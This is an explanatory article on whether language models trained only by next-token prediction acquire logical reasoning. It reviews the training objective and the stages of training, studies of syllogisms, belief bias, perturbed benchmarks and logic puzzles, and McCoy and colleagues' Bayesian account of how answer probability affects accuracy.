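# Logical reasoning in language models trained only on text, and the separation of language from reasoning

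## What is claimed about models trained only on text?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. Developers train it on a very large body of text by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit that text as closely as possible. Language models have written grammatical English since GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers disagree about how much logical reasoning the models acquire through this training. Logical reasoning here means deciding what follows from given premises by their form alone, whether or not the conclusion is plausible.

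A common claim is that models trained only on text have little ability to reason logically. Sileo (2024) opens *Scaling Synthetic Logical Reasoning Datasets with Context-Sensitive Declarative Grammars* with this claim, describing their "lackluster capabilities at logical reasoning". The paper's proposed remedy is to train them to match the output of theorem provers, programs that derive conclusions by exact rules. The leading systems of late 2026 have proved open theorems, but this does not directly refute the claim because they learned from much more than text prediction.

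### Next-token prediction

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Training minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. In the standard form, which *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out, the loss on a passage x₁, …, x_K is

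L = −Σₖ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁),

that is, the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens). If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.61, and at a probability of 1 it adds nothing. Over a large corpus the loss reaches its minimum when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which each continuation follows each context. Nothing in the formula refers to whether a continuation is true, or whether it follows from what came before.

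### Logical validity

An argument is valid when no possible situation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. Theorem provers usually test the equivalent condition that the premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true together.

Modus ponens and modus tollens are two of the simplest valid forms of argument. Modus ponens goes from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". For example, if a number is divisible by four, it is even; 52 is divisible by four, so 52 is even. Modus tollens goes from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". For example, if the battery is flat, the car will not start; the car starts, so the battery is not flat. A syllogism links categories, as in "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; therefore penguins can fly." That argument is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though the first premise and the conclusion are false. Someone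 who rejects the inference because penguins cannot fly is using knowledge of penguins, which is a different ability from judging validity and often a more useful one.

The opposite case is an invalid argument that sounds fine. Sileo gives the example "Everyone who is happy is rich. Mary is rich." These premises don't determine whether Mary is happy, though a hasty reader may well conclude that she is.

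An argument's validity depends only on its form. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, give three equally valid examples of modus ponens, one with true premises, one with a false premise and one with invented objects such as a "Foo star". They also point out that learning from examples is difficult because the same examples can fit more than one rule. Examples about the Earth fit modus ponens, but they fit equally well a rule under which Q follows from "P" and "if P then Q" only when the statements mention the Earth. People tend to infer the simpler, general rule, but Morishita and colleagues think it is unclear whether a neural network does.

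### Where likely and valid come apart

Next-token prediction favours valid inference to the extent that the writers of the training text reasoned validly. Suppose the two premises about Mary appear a hundred times in a corpus, and seventy writers conclude that she is happy while thirty say correctly that nothing follows. If each continuation is a single token, the model with the lowest average loss, 0.61, gives the fallacy a probability of 0.7 and the correct reply 0.3. A model that gives the correct reply a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 3.23, so training would push it towards the fallacy. If the proportions were reversed, the model with the lowest loss would give the correct reply a probability of 0.7.

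The example is too simple in one respect, because a network uses the same parameters for every context rather than keeping a separate tally for each. A general rule that predicts many passages well may override local habits. The K2 Team relies on something like this in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its account of six openly released models. The team treats each token as a label for the context before it, so "2+2=5" is one wrong label among many right ones. It also deliberately keeps machine-written solutions that contain mistakes.

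Clean text would not remove every error either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining as density estimation, the fitting of a probability distribution to data, and prove a lower bound on the errors that result even when the training text has none. They turn the model into a classifier that labels a string "valid" (here in the broad sense of free from error) when its probability exceeds a threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of good strings and random errors. The bound is strongest for arbitrary facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus occur only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. In logic, a short set of rules separates valid steps from invalid ones, and a good enough learner could find them. The theorem by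 itself therefore gives no reason to expect poor logic, and evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### What "text-only" includes

In this debate, text-only training means learning solely by predicting the next token of existing text, with no program or person checking whether an answer is right. The text may be of any kind, not only ordinary prose. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in full how a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI was trained. The models' main corpus of about 5.9 trillion tokens is 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic documents, 6.89% computer code and 2.56% web pages about mathematics. It includes proofs and programs that people wrote, and a model that learns some logic from them has still learned it from text alone. Sileo's phrase "natural language" is narrower, and results from a corpus that includes code may not apply to one without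 it.

The definition excludes any checker, such as a solver that derives or verifies answers by exact rules, a program that runs code against tests, or a reward for correct answers. Each of these adds to training a judgment of correctness that the loss does not contain.

By this standard, few recent models are strictly text-only, even before fine-tuning. About 10 trillion of the tokens used to train *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, and nearly 17% of the corpus consists of worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Nobody checked most of these solutions, but machines wrote them, and machine-written text can pass on skills that its source acquired by other means. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare exception, TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it books. Its base version scores 27.9% on the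 harder part of a school science test, where guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scores 51.6%. The gap is weak evidence about logical ability, because TypewriterLM's corpus is around a hundredth the size of Olmo 3's and the questions are about modern science.

"Text-only" can also mean that a model has never processed images or sound, which causes some confusion. Whether a system needs senses or a body to know what words refer to is a separate question. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) lists lack of embodiment separately from the effects of probability, its main subject. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a model that handles audio and video was trained only on written problems, its average score on audio-visual tests rose from 39.80 to 47.50. This training was text-only in the sense that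 it used no pictures or recordings, but it still involved checking, because it used reinforcement learning, in which a reward steers the model.

### From base model to reasoning model

Olmo 3 illustrates the training stages well because its developers released the data for each. The first and longest stage is pretraining on the main corpus. Midtraining follows, using the same loss on a smaller, more selective mix of 100 billion tokens. A short stage of training on longer documents then completes the base model. Building the base model uses over 90% of all the computation, most of it in pretraining.

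Further training then makes the base model usable. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example requests with good answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses that this uses the same next-token objective on a smaller, better dataset. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and an update makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

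Depending on the data, these steps produce either an instruction-tuned model, which answers directly, or a reasoning model, which first writes out long intermediate reasoning called a chain of thought. Base models can also write one if prompted to, and McCoy and colleagues note that such prompting can raise accuracy substantially. Reinforcement learning pushes models towards chains that end in a right answer.

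| Stage | What the model learns from | Text-only? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, documents, code | Yes, if the corpus holds no checked or solver-made data |
| Midtraining | A selected mix, now often with worked reasoning | Sometimes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Same loss, but usually someone chose the answers for quality |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | No |
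| RLVR | A program's verdict on the model's own attempts | No |

Training recipes are more complicated in practice. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an early and influential reasoning model, alternated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice, using the model's own best outputs as material for the second round of fine-tuning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes running RLVR separately for a direct model and a reasoning model. Its developers preferred program checks to human ratings because ratings require a second model trained to predict what people like, and that model's errors would have carried over into the training.

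The distinction between base models and models with further training has also become less clear. About 8% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix consists of reasoning traces from other models, and Python programs had removed the wrong answers from one small part of it. *It's All Training* (2026) describes the extreme case, a fully synthetic corpus that includes instructions, answer formats and reasoning. Two otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs could not produce a valid multiple-choice answer without further training, and even then they scored 11 to 17 points lower than the model trained on the synthetic corpus. Anyone who tests a "base model" in 2026 therefore has to check what was in its corpus, because the label no longer rules out training on instructions and reasoning.

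### The claim in three parts

Sileo's two sentences run together three statements that need different evidence.

1. The deficit: text-only models are poor at logical reasoning.
2. The explanation: the cause is next-word prediction itself, or the fact that language and reasoning are separate abilities.
3. The remedy: symbolic supervision, meaning training on data generated from formal rules or with rewards from a formal checker, repairs the deficit.

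Sileo cites two papers for the deficit, but neither quite states it, and both are better evidence about the explanation than about the deficit itself. McCoy and colleagues argue that models do worse when a task or its answer is improbable, and they explicitly limit their claims to "X is harder than Y", never "models can't do X". Their eleven tasks include ciphers, counting and sorting but no test of deduction, and the models they used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had training beyond text prediction. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, argue that next-word prediction brings mastery of linguistic form but "not necessarily" of the reasoning needed to use language in the world. They also concede that much of human thinking is conveyed through language and so can be learned from it.

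Any of the three statements could be true without the others. Morishita and colleagues accept the deficit but attribute it mainly to the corpus, because people seldom reason rigorously in writing and online debate is full of fallacies. If they are right, next-word prediction is not the main cause, and training on better text with the same loss should help. The remedy might also improve models that had no particular deficit, because practice helps, or it might raise scores only on the generated problems.

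Symbolic supervision comes in three forms. The first is fine-tuning on worked deductions. For example, Morishita and colleagues use a program that builds a proof of one to eight steps in logical symbols, adds misleading premises that are not quite sufficient, and translates the whole into English with content drawn from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words. The model must then write out the steps. The second is pretraining on formal data, before or alongside ordinary text. The third is reinforcement learning in which a checker supplies the reward.

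In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) built a generator that can supply worked deductions, formal pretraining data and checked rewards. It produces problems in logic, planning, grammar, causal reasoning and algebra, verifies the answers with external solvers, and adds solver-derived reasoning steps where it can. The same code can score a model's answers for reinforcement learning, but so far they have tested the generator only as a source of training text, on models with under 100 million parameters. Worked deductions and formal pretraining data change only the text and keep the ordinary next-token loss, whereas a checked reward changes what training optimises. If the first two were enough to repair the deficit, it would be hard to keep attributing the deficit to the loss.

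## How well do such models do on tests of logic?

Most of the best-known logic tests used models with training beyond text prediction, so they are only indirect evidence about text-only training. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 included base models. These models beat the average person on some syllogisms, failed almost completely on others, and did no better than guessing on short proofs. Reasoning models have since scored almost perfectly on syllogisms, but larger puzzles have remained harder.

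### Syllogisms in base models and people

Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, tested base models on the same kinds of syllogism that psychologists had given to people. Each premise takes one of four forms ("all", "some", "no" and "some are not"), and the terms can be arranged in four orders, which makes 64 pairs of premises. A conclusion linking the two outer terms follows from 27 of these pairs, and nothing follows from the other 37. Eisape and colleagues filled each pair with 30 sets of unrelated nouns, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that beliefs about the world would help little.

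The researchers tested four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and three of Meta's Llama 2, none of them fine-tuned. All were trained only on text, although PaLM 2's corpus included code and mathematics. The prompt listed the possible conclusions and told the model to think step by step. The human answers came from 139 people in an earlier online experiment.

On the 27 pairs with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best PaLM 2 model about 75% of the time. The Llama 2 models did about as well as people. On the other 37 pairs, the PaLM 2 models scored close to zero because they hardly ever answered "nothing follows". People are reluctant to give that answer too, but much less so. A model that gets 75% of the 27 and none of the 37 scores about 32% overall, so the finding that these models are more logical than people holds only for problems that have a conclusion. The models'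 failure to answer "nothing follows" is partly due to the prompt. Eisape and colleagues found it particularly severe with step-by-step prompting, and they describe another way of testing the models that can elicit that answer.

The models made some of the same errors as people. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. The correct conclusion is that some chemists are not artists (the bakers, assuming there are any), and people gave it only 3% of the time. PaLM 2 models confidently made the same sort of mistake. But the larger ones also solved several syllogisms that most people get wrong, which is hard to explain if text prediction only reproduces common human errors. Eisape and colleagues suggest that the code in the corpus may have helped, though they did not test this. It is also possible that people reason more carefully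 in writing than in online experiments.

### Valid steps and finished proofs

Unlike a syllogism, many logical problems take several steps. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a program that generates problems requiring one, three or five uses of modus ponens. Each problem lists facts about categories, usually invented ones such as the "wumpus", and gives a statement to mark true or false. Some of the facts are irrelevant. The program writes every sentence from a logical formula, so Saparov and He could translate a model's chain of thought back into formulas and check each step. Each prompt contained eight solved problems followed by the one to solve.

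The researchers checked whether each step was valid and whether it helped the proof. For example, a model trying to prove that Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous can correctly infer from "Fae is a carnivore" and "every carnivore is a mammal" that Fae is a mammal, but this doesn't help with the proof. In the five-step problems about invented categories, 93.2% of the best model's steps were strictly valid and 5.9% were invalid. Its accuracy still fell to chance when the facts appeared in the reverse of the order the proof needed. In failed proofs, the first mistake was usually a valid but unhelpful step, and the longer the model then spent away from the correct path, the less likely it was to return. Problems with true facts about real animals were much easier, because the model could use facts from its training to skip steps.

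Only text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with further training on human feedback, beat chance, so the figure of 93.2% does not describe text-only training. The original GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only on text, did about as well as text-davinci-001, an earlier tuned version. Saparov and He could not explain why text-davinci-002 did so much better than its predecessor, so their results do not show that feedback training caused the improvement.

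### Believable conclusions

People's beliefs affect how they reason about familiar things. They reason more accurately when the subject matter supports the correct inference than when it conflicts with it, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, many people accept that if every student reads and some readers write essays, then some students write essays. Far fewer accept that if every student reads and some readers are professors, then some students are professors. Both arguments have the same invalid form.

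In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and models the same new problems of three kinds. In the easiest kind, they completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". Both groups were accurate, and content made no significant difference. In the syllogism task, they judged whether an argument was valid. People and all the models did better when belief and logic agreed, and their main error was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. In a 1983 experiment the paper cites, people made this error about 90% of the time.

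The third kind was the Wason selection task, in which four cards show, for example, D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other, and participants must choose the two cards that could disprove it. The answer is D and 7, but people often choose D and 3. Random picks would be right one time in six, and Lampinen and colleagues' participants did not do significantly better overall. The slowest 15% beat chance, but only on realistic rules, such as one about the legal drinking age. The models were generally more accurate than people on this task and showed a larger content effect. In earlier research, even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of the abstract versions right, so the choice of human baseline matters less here than one might expect.

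Three of the models were base models (Chinchilla and two sizes of PaLM 2) and two had instruction tuning. Content effects appeared in both groups, so text prediction is enough to produce them. The models reason badly compared with a theorem prover, which makes no such errors and is the teacher Sileo proposes, but they reason about as well as ordinary adults.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites evidence that content effects extend beyond syllogisms and conditionals to various rules of propositional logic. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises a study by Kim and colleagues, who found that models learn ways of reasoning that work for any content, but that knowledge of the world interferes with them. The systems described in that paper and in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) competed in a shared task on syllogisms that penalises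 content effects. The organisers divide a system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the size of the content effect, so a CE of 1 lowers a system's score by about 41%.

Belief bias has nearly disappeared in the best recent models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. It measured the bias as accuracy on problems where belief and logic agree minus accuracy on problems where they conflict. The bias was under 2 percentage points in the top models and as high as 46.9 points in a weaker one.

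The larger figure is doubtful, however. Half of the 160 syllogisms use nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues count all of these as having unbelievable conclusions. Their totals imply that a model answering "incorrect" to every problem would score 78% where belief and logic agree and 26% where they conflict. It would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points without using any beliefs. The figure for the top models is more reliable, because some of them judged validity perfectly and so could not have shown any bias.

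### Changed assumptions, names and numbers

High scores on familiar problems may come from memory. Researchers can test for this by altering a task slightly while keeping the method of solving it the same. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this for 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). For the logic task, they rewrote the premises of 81 problems to contradict common sense. GPT-4, told to think step by step, solved 98.8% of the original problems and 82.7% of the rewritten ones. GPT-3.5 fell from 65.4% to 42.0%.

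The drop was much larger in arithmetic. GPT-4's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers was 98.2% in ordinary base 10 but 38.6% in base 9, where the number after 8 is written 10. GPT-4 could usually name the next number in base 9, which suggests that it had not simply ignored the instruction to use that base. Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely partly on procedures tied to the usual version of a task, though most scores on the altered versions were still above chance.

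Lack of practice could explain much of the gap. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt to unfamiliar conditions given enough time, but they did not test any. They also didn't know how developers had trained the four models, so the results can't be attributed to text prediction alone.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, accuracy on the original problems was well above the average for the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8b. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. One explanation they mention is contamination,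 meaning that some of the original problems may have been in the training data.

They also point to the spread between versions, which was over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random slips alone could produce a spread that large. Suppose a model solves each problem with a probability of 0.8. Over 100 problems, its score would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18.

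One test added a clause to math problems that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses cut one small model's accuracy by over 65%, and even o1-preview's accuracy fell significantly. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same problem without the extra clause often didn't help.

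Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. But school problems seldom include irrelevant details, and some pupils would probably subtract the kiwis too. The test included no human participants. The weakness also appeared in o1-mini and o1-preview, which are reasoning models, so it was not limited to text-only training.

### Larger puzzles

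*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,000 generated logic grid puzzles of the kind found in magazines. Each has two to six houses in a row and two to six attributes, such as the occupant's name, drink and hobby. Clues like "the person who likes milk is Eric" together allow only one solution, and a program removes clues as long as that solution stays unique. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements, or 1,296 for three houses and four attributes and about 10¹⁷ for six of each. A model solves a puzzle only if it fills in every cell correctly.

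| Model | Reasoning model? | All puzzles | Smallest puzzles | Largest puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 81.0% | 97.2% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 78.7% | 98.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | No | 36.2% | 84.7% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | No | 32.6% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 31.7% | 80.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 12.8% | 39.4% | 0.0% |

Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters doubled Llama's score on the smallest puzzles but made no difference on the largest. Reasoning training improved scores at every puzzle size, partly because reasoning models write more. On average, o1-mini and o1-preview used over 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per puzzle, about ten times as many as GPT-4o. With 128 attempts per puzzle, GPT-4o solved 69.1% of the puzzles at least once, but taking its most common answers raised its score only to 37.6%. These results date from February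 2025 and include no current model.

Lin and colleagues call the decline on bigger puzzles a "curse of complexity". Reasoning training moves the point at which accuracy collapses but doesn't remove the decline. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured this decline in five models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from R1. In tasks such as adding a list of numbers, accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list. About 63% of the total decline had occurred by a length of about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest.

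A model that uses a correct method but occasionally makes mistakes should show an exponential decline. If errors were independent across numbers, those lengths would correspond to error rates of about 3.7% and 0.3% per number. People also make mistakes when adding several hundred numbers by hand, so failure on long problems does not by itself show that a model lacks the rule.

### GPT-5 and the claim of a permanent limit

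In June 2026, Dong, Jamnik and Liò tested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano on all 256 types of syllogism, counting each combination of premises and conclusion as a separate type (*Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, 2026). They wrote each type in several styles, using ordinary words, joined words such as "City_Socrates", single letters and long random strings. Depending on the style, GPT-5 judged 98.0% to 100% of the types correctly, and GPT-5-nano 96.5% to 98.4%. Only 24 of the types are valid, so a system that always answered "invalid" would score 90.6%. The error counts are therefore more informative than the percentages. GPT-5 made at most five errors in any style, and GPT-5-nano at most nine.

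GPT-5 got its perfect score on the random strings, so meaningless terms did not lower its accuracy. Its explanations were less reliable. When an answer counts only if the explanation is also right, GPT-5 scored 90% to 93%, and GPT-5-nano scored 62.5% with ordinary words. In an earlier test by the same group, the best scores on this stricter measure were 46.9% for GPT-3.5 and 82.4% for GPT-4o.

The GPT-5 results do not support Dong and colleagues' conclusion that no amount of data or training time can guarantee "symbolic-level" reasoning, which they define as recognising every valid syllogism and constructing a counterexample to every invalid one. They tested two finished models without varying either one's training data, so the experiment shows nothing about what more data would do. Scores have been rising across generations of models. Since GPT-5 is a reasoning model, a limit in its performance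 would also not be specific to text-only training.

Dong and colleagues' theoretical arguments also have gaps. They point out that "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply both "all A are C" and "some A are C", but a model can't give both conclusions a probability of 1 because its probabilities must add up to 1. This limits a model that has to choose one continuation, but a model can still judge each conclusion separately and call both valid with near certainty. They also argue that learning ends once accuracy reaches 100%, which leaves faulty explanations uncorrected. But the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as long as the correct tokens have a probability below 1, and developers can train a model on explanations too.

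Dong and colleagues varied the training data of only one system, Euler Net, a network that reads syllogisms as pictures of circles. Its accuracy on random pictures rose from 56.0% to 97.8% over 19 rounds of training that included its own errors. It still misread pictures with incomplete circles, and Dong and colleagues argue that nobody could list every such unexpected input. That is a problem for Euler Net, but it doesn't apply directly to written syllogisms, which have only 256 forms. They are right that a perfect score on a finite test cannot prove that a system will always be correct, though this is true of any system that people judge only by its answers. A theorem prover deserves more trust because people can inspect its rules.

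### Comparing a base model with its trained version

None of these studies compares a base model with its own reasoning-trained version on the same logic test, which would be the best way to isolate the effect of text-only training. Laber and colleagues tested five reasoning models but not their base models. On ZebraLogic, DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 22.1% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.7%, but DeepSeek built R1 on a later base model, V3, so the difference reflects more than reasoning training.

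The most closely matched comparisons are between models with and without instruction tuning. Lampinen and colleagues found that PaLM 2-L and its instruction-tuned counterpart, Flan-PaLM 2, had similar accuracy and content effects. In Saparov and He's experiment, the original GPT-3 matched the instruction-tuned text-davinci-001. Instruction tuning apparently did little for logic in these cases, so it is a less serious confound than it first seems, at least for models of that period. These comparisons did not test the effect of reinforcement learning on problems with checked answers.

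Answer format is a bigger obstacle to a fair comparison, because a base model might not give its answer in a form a program can read. Wu and colleagues left out open models for this reason. Lampinen and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, correcting each for how likely it was without the question. Without this correction, several models classified every syllogism as valid. Solved examples in the prompt improved accuracy slightly but did not eliminate the content effects. A fair test therefore has to check whether a base model's low score comes from poor logic, an unsuitable format or a general preference for one answer.

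Contamination can distort the comparison in the other direction. PrOntoQA and ZebraLogic generate new puzzles, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. But it may have been trained on thousands of puzzles of the same design, particularly now that developers use generated logic problems in training. If only the reasoning-trained version was trained on such puzzles, its higher score may come from familiarity with the design rather than better logic in general. Testing both versions on a kind of problem that neither was trained on would help to distinguish the two explanations.

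## Why would next-word prediction make accuracy depend on how likely the answer is?

Low scores on logic tests do not show what causes them. The best-known explanation that starts from the training itself comes from McCoy and colleagues. They argue that a model trained to predict text will favour probable text even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher. They call the traces that next-word prediction leaves in other tasks "embers of autoregression". (Autoregression is the technical name for predicting each word from the words before it.)

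### Predicting errors from the training problem

McCoy and colleagues call their method the teleological approach, from the Greek word for goal. They ask what problem a system developed to solve, then look for tasks where a good solution to that problem would cause mistakes. Biologists often reason this way. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, so it should have a good memory for places. It does beat the scrub jay, which relies much less on buried food, in tests of spatial memory. The same reasoning explains some defects, such as human back pain, which occurs partly because the mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs.

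The problem for a language model is to predict the next word of internet text using a neural network. McCoy and colleagues leave later training out of their analysis. They conjecture that next-word prediction shapes a model more because it takes up far more of the training. Most of the computation in Olmo 3's training went to next-word prediction, which supports their premise, but a short stage of later training could still change a model's behaviour a great deal.

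This way of choosing tests can reveal weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. To test whether a model can decode a cipher, someone would normally encode ordinary sentences and count the correct answers. Improbable sentences are rare in ordinary text, so this test would not show whether accuracy falls on them.

### The argument from Bayes' rule

To answer a question, a language model has to find a probable continuation of the prompt. Bayes' rule breaks down the probability of each possible answer:

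P(answer | prompt) = P(prompt | answer) × P(answer) / P(prompt).

P(prompt) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one comes out on top. That leaves

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer).

The likelihood, P(prompt | answer), measures how well the answer fits the prompt. The prior, P(answer), measures how common the answer is as text, regardless of the prompt.

One of McCoy and colleagues' own test sentences shows how the prior can win. They used a cipher called rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The coded sentence decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Its last word is "bjy", whereas "own" would have been "bja". Suppose that a model decodes well but not perfectly, and that the numbers are as follows (they are invented for illustration):

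| Last word | Likelihood | Prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "owl" (correct) | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| "own" (wrong) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The coded text fits "owl" 45 times as well, but "own" is 100 times as common, so the wrong answer is more than twice as probable as the correct one. If the model became better at decoding and the likelihood of "own" fell below 0.009, the correct answer would be more probable. If the likelihood of every wrong answer fell to zero, the correct answer would have a probability of 1, however rare it was.

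In a task with only one right answer, the prior therefore matters only to the extent that decoding is inexact. McCoy and colleagues still expect some effect because neural networks seldom give any answer a probability of exactly zero. Bayes' rule describes the problem, and a system that solves it well should behave roughly as though it had combined a likelihood and a prior, but they do not claim that a model calculates these quantities.

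Relying on the prior can be reasonable. If "own" is 100 times as common as "owl" at the end of such sentences, someone reading a smudged code should guess "own". Guessing this way gives more right answers on ordinary text and fewer on unusual text. The argument would also apply to any other system that decodes imperfectly and has learned which answers are common. Next-word prediction adds a particular prior, based on how often people write things on the internet, and a reason to expect the same prior to affect very different tasks.

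McCoy and colleagues make two further predictions that do not follow from the formula alone. They expect models to do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty, because models have had less training on them. Less training also makes the likelihood less precise, which gives the prior more influence. They also expect improbable prompts to lower accuracy, but less often than improbable answers do. A rare prompt should matter only when the task depends on that input having appeared in training, whereas the probability of the answer should matter whenever the model's estimate is uncertain.

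### Tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks: shift ciphers such as rot-13, a keyboard-based cipher, Pig Latin, reversing lists of words, swapping articles with neighbouring words, forming acronyms, counting, sorting, multiplication, applying a linear function and recalling birthdays. Most of these tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well for any input. In nearly all the tests, the models had to answer without a chain of thought.

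To vary sentence probability, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with grammatical but unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words to make a third, even less likely set. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Because models process tokens and not letters, the researchers also checked that both models could spell, and each spelled over 99% of 1,000 words correctly.

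The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| What varied | Task | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Translating from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Answer | Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |
| Task | Acronyms from first or second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order | 80% | 32% |
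| Task | Calculating 9x/5 + 32 or 7x/5 + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Prompt | Encoding into rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Prompt | Recalling a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |

A shuffled sentence differs from a news sentence in more than its probability, so the first few rows are open to other explanations. In one of the more convincing experiments, the researchers changed a single word in each sentence to a similar but implausible one, as with "owl". Both models wrote the plausible word more often than the correct one. This is stronger evidence for the argument than a low score would be, because the argument predicts which wrong answer the models will give.

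Rot-13 shifts each letter 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. Yet GPT-4 got 51% of ordinary sentences right when the output was English and only 21% when the output was in rot-13. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in counting, where GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when a list contained 30 letters and 17% of the time when it contained 29. A list of 29 is no harder to count, but people write "30" more often.

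When GPT-4 could hardly decode a cipher, it often produced famous lines instead. Given a rot-10 encoding of a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university, it wrote the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The formula implies this behavior, because when the likelihood contains almost no information, the output depends mostly on the prior.

The effects of task rarity were often larger. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three (the Caesar cipher), but only 2% with a shift of two. Shifts of one and three are common in explanations of ciphers. Rot-13, a shift of 13, is even more common in a large sample of web text because people use it to hide spoilers, but GPT-4 was less accurate on it than on shifts of one and three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the sample may not match GPT-4's training data.

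Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4's accuracy at sorting words differed greatly between the two. Sorting numbers served as a control, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%).

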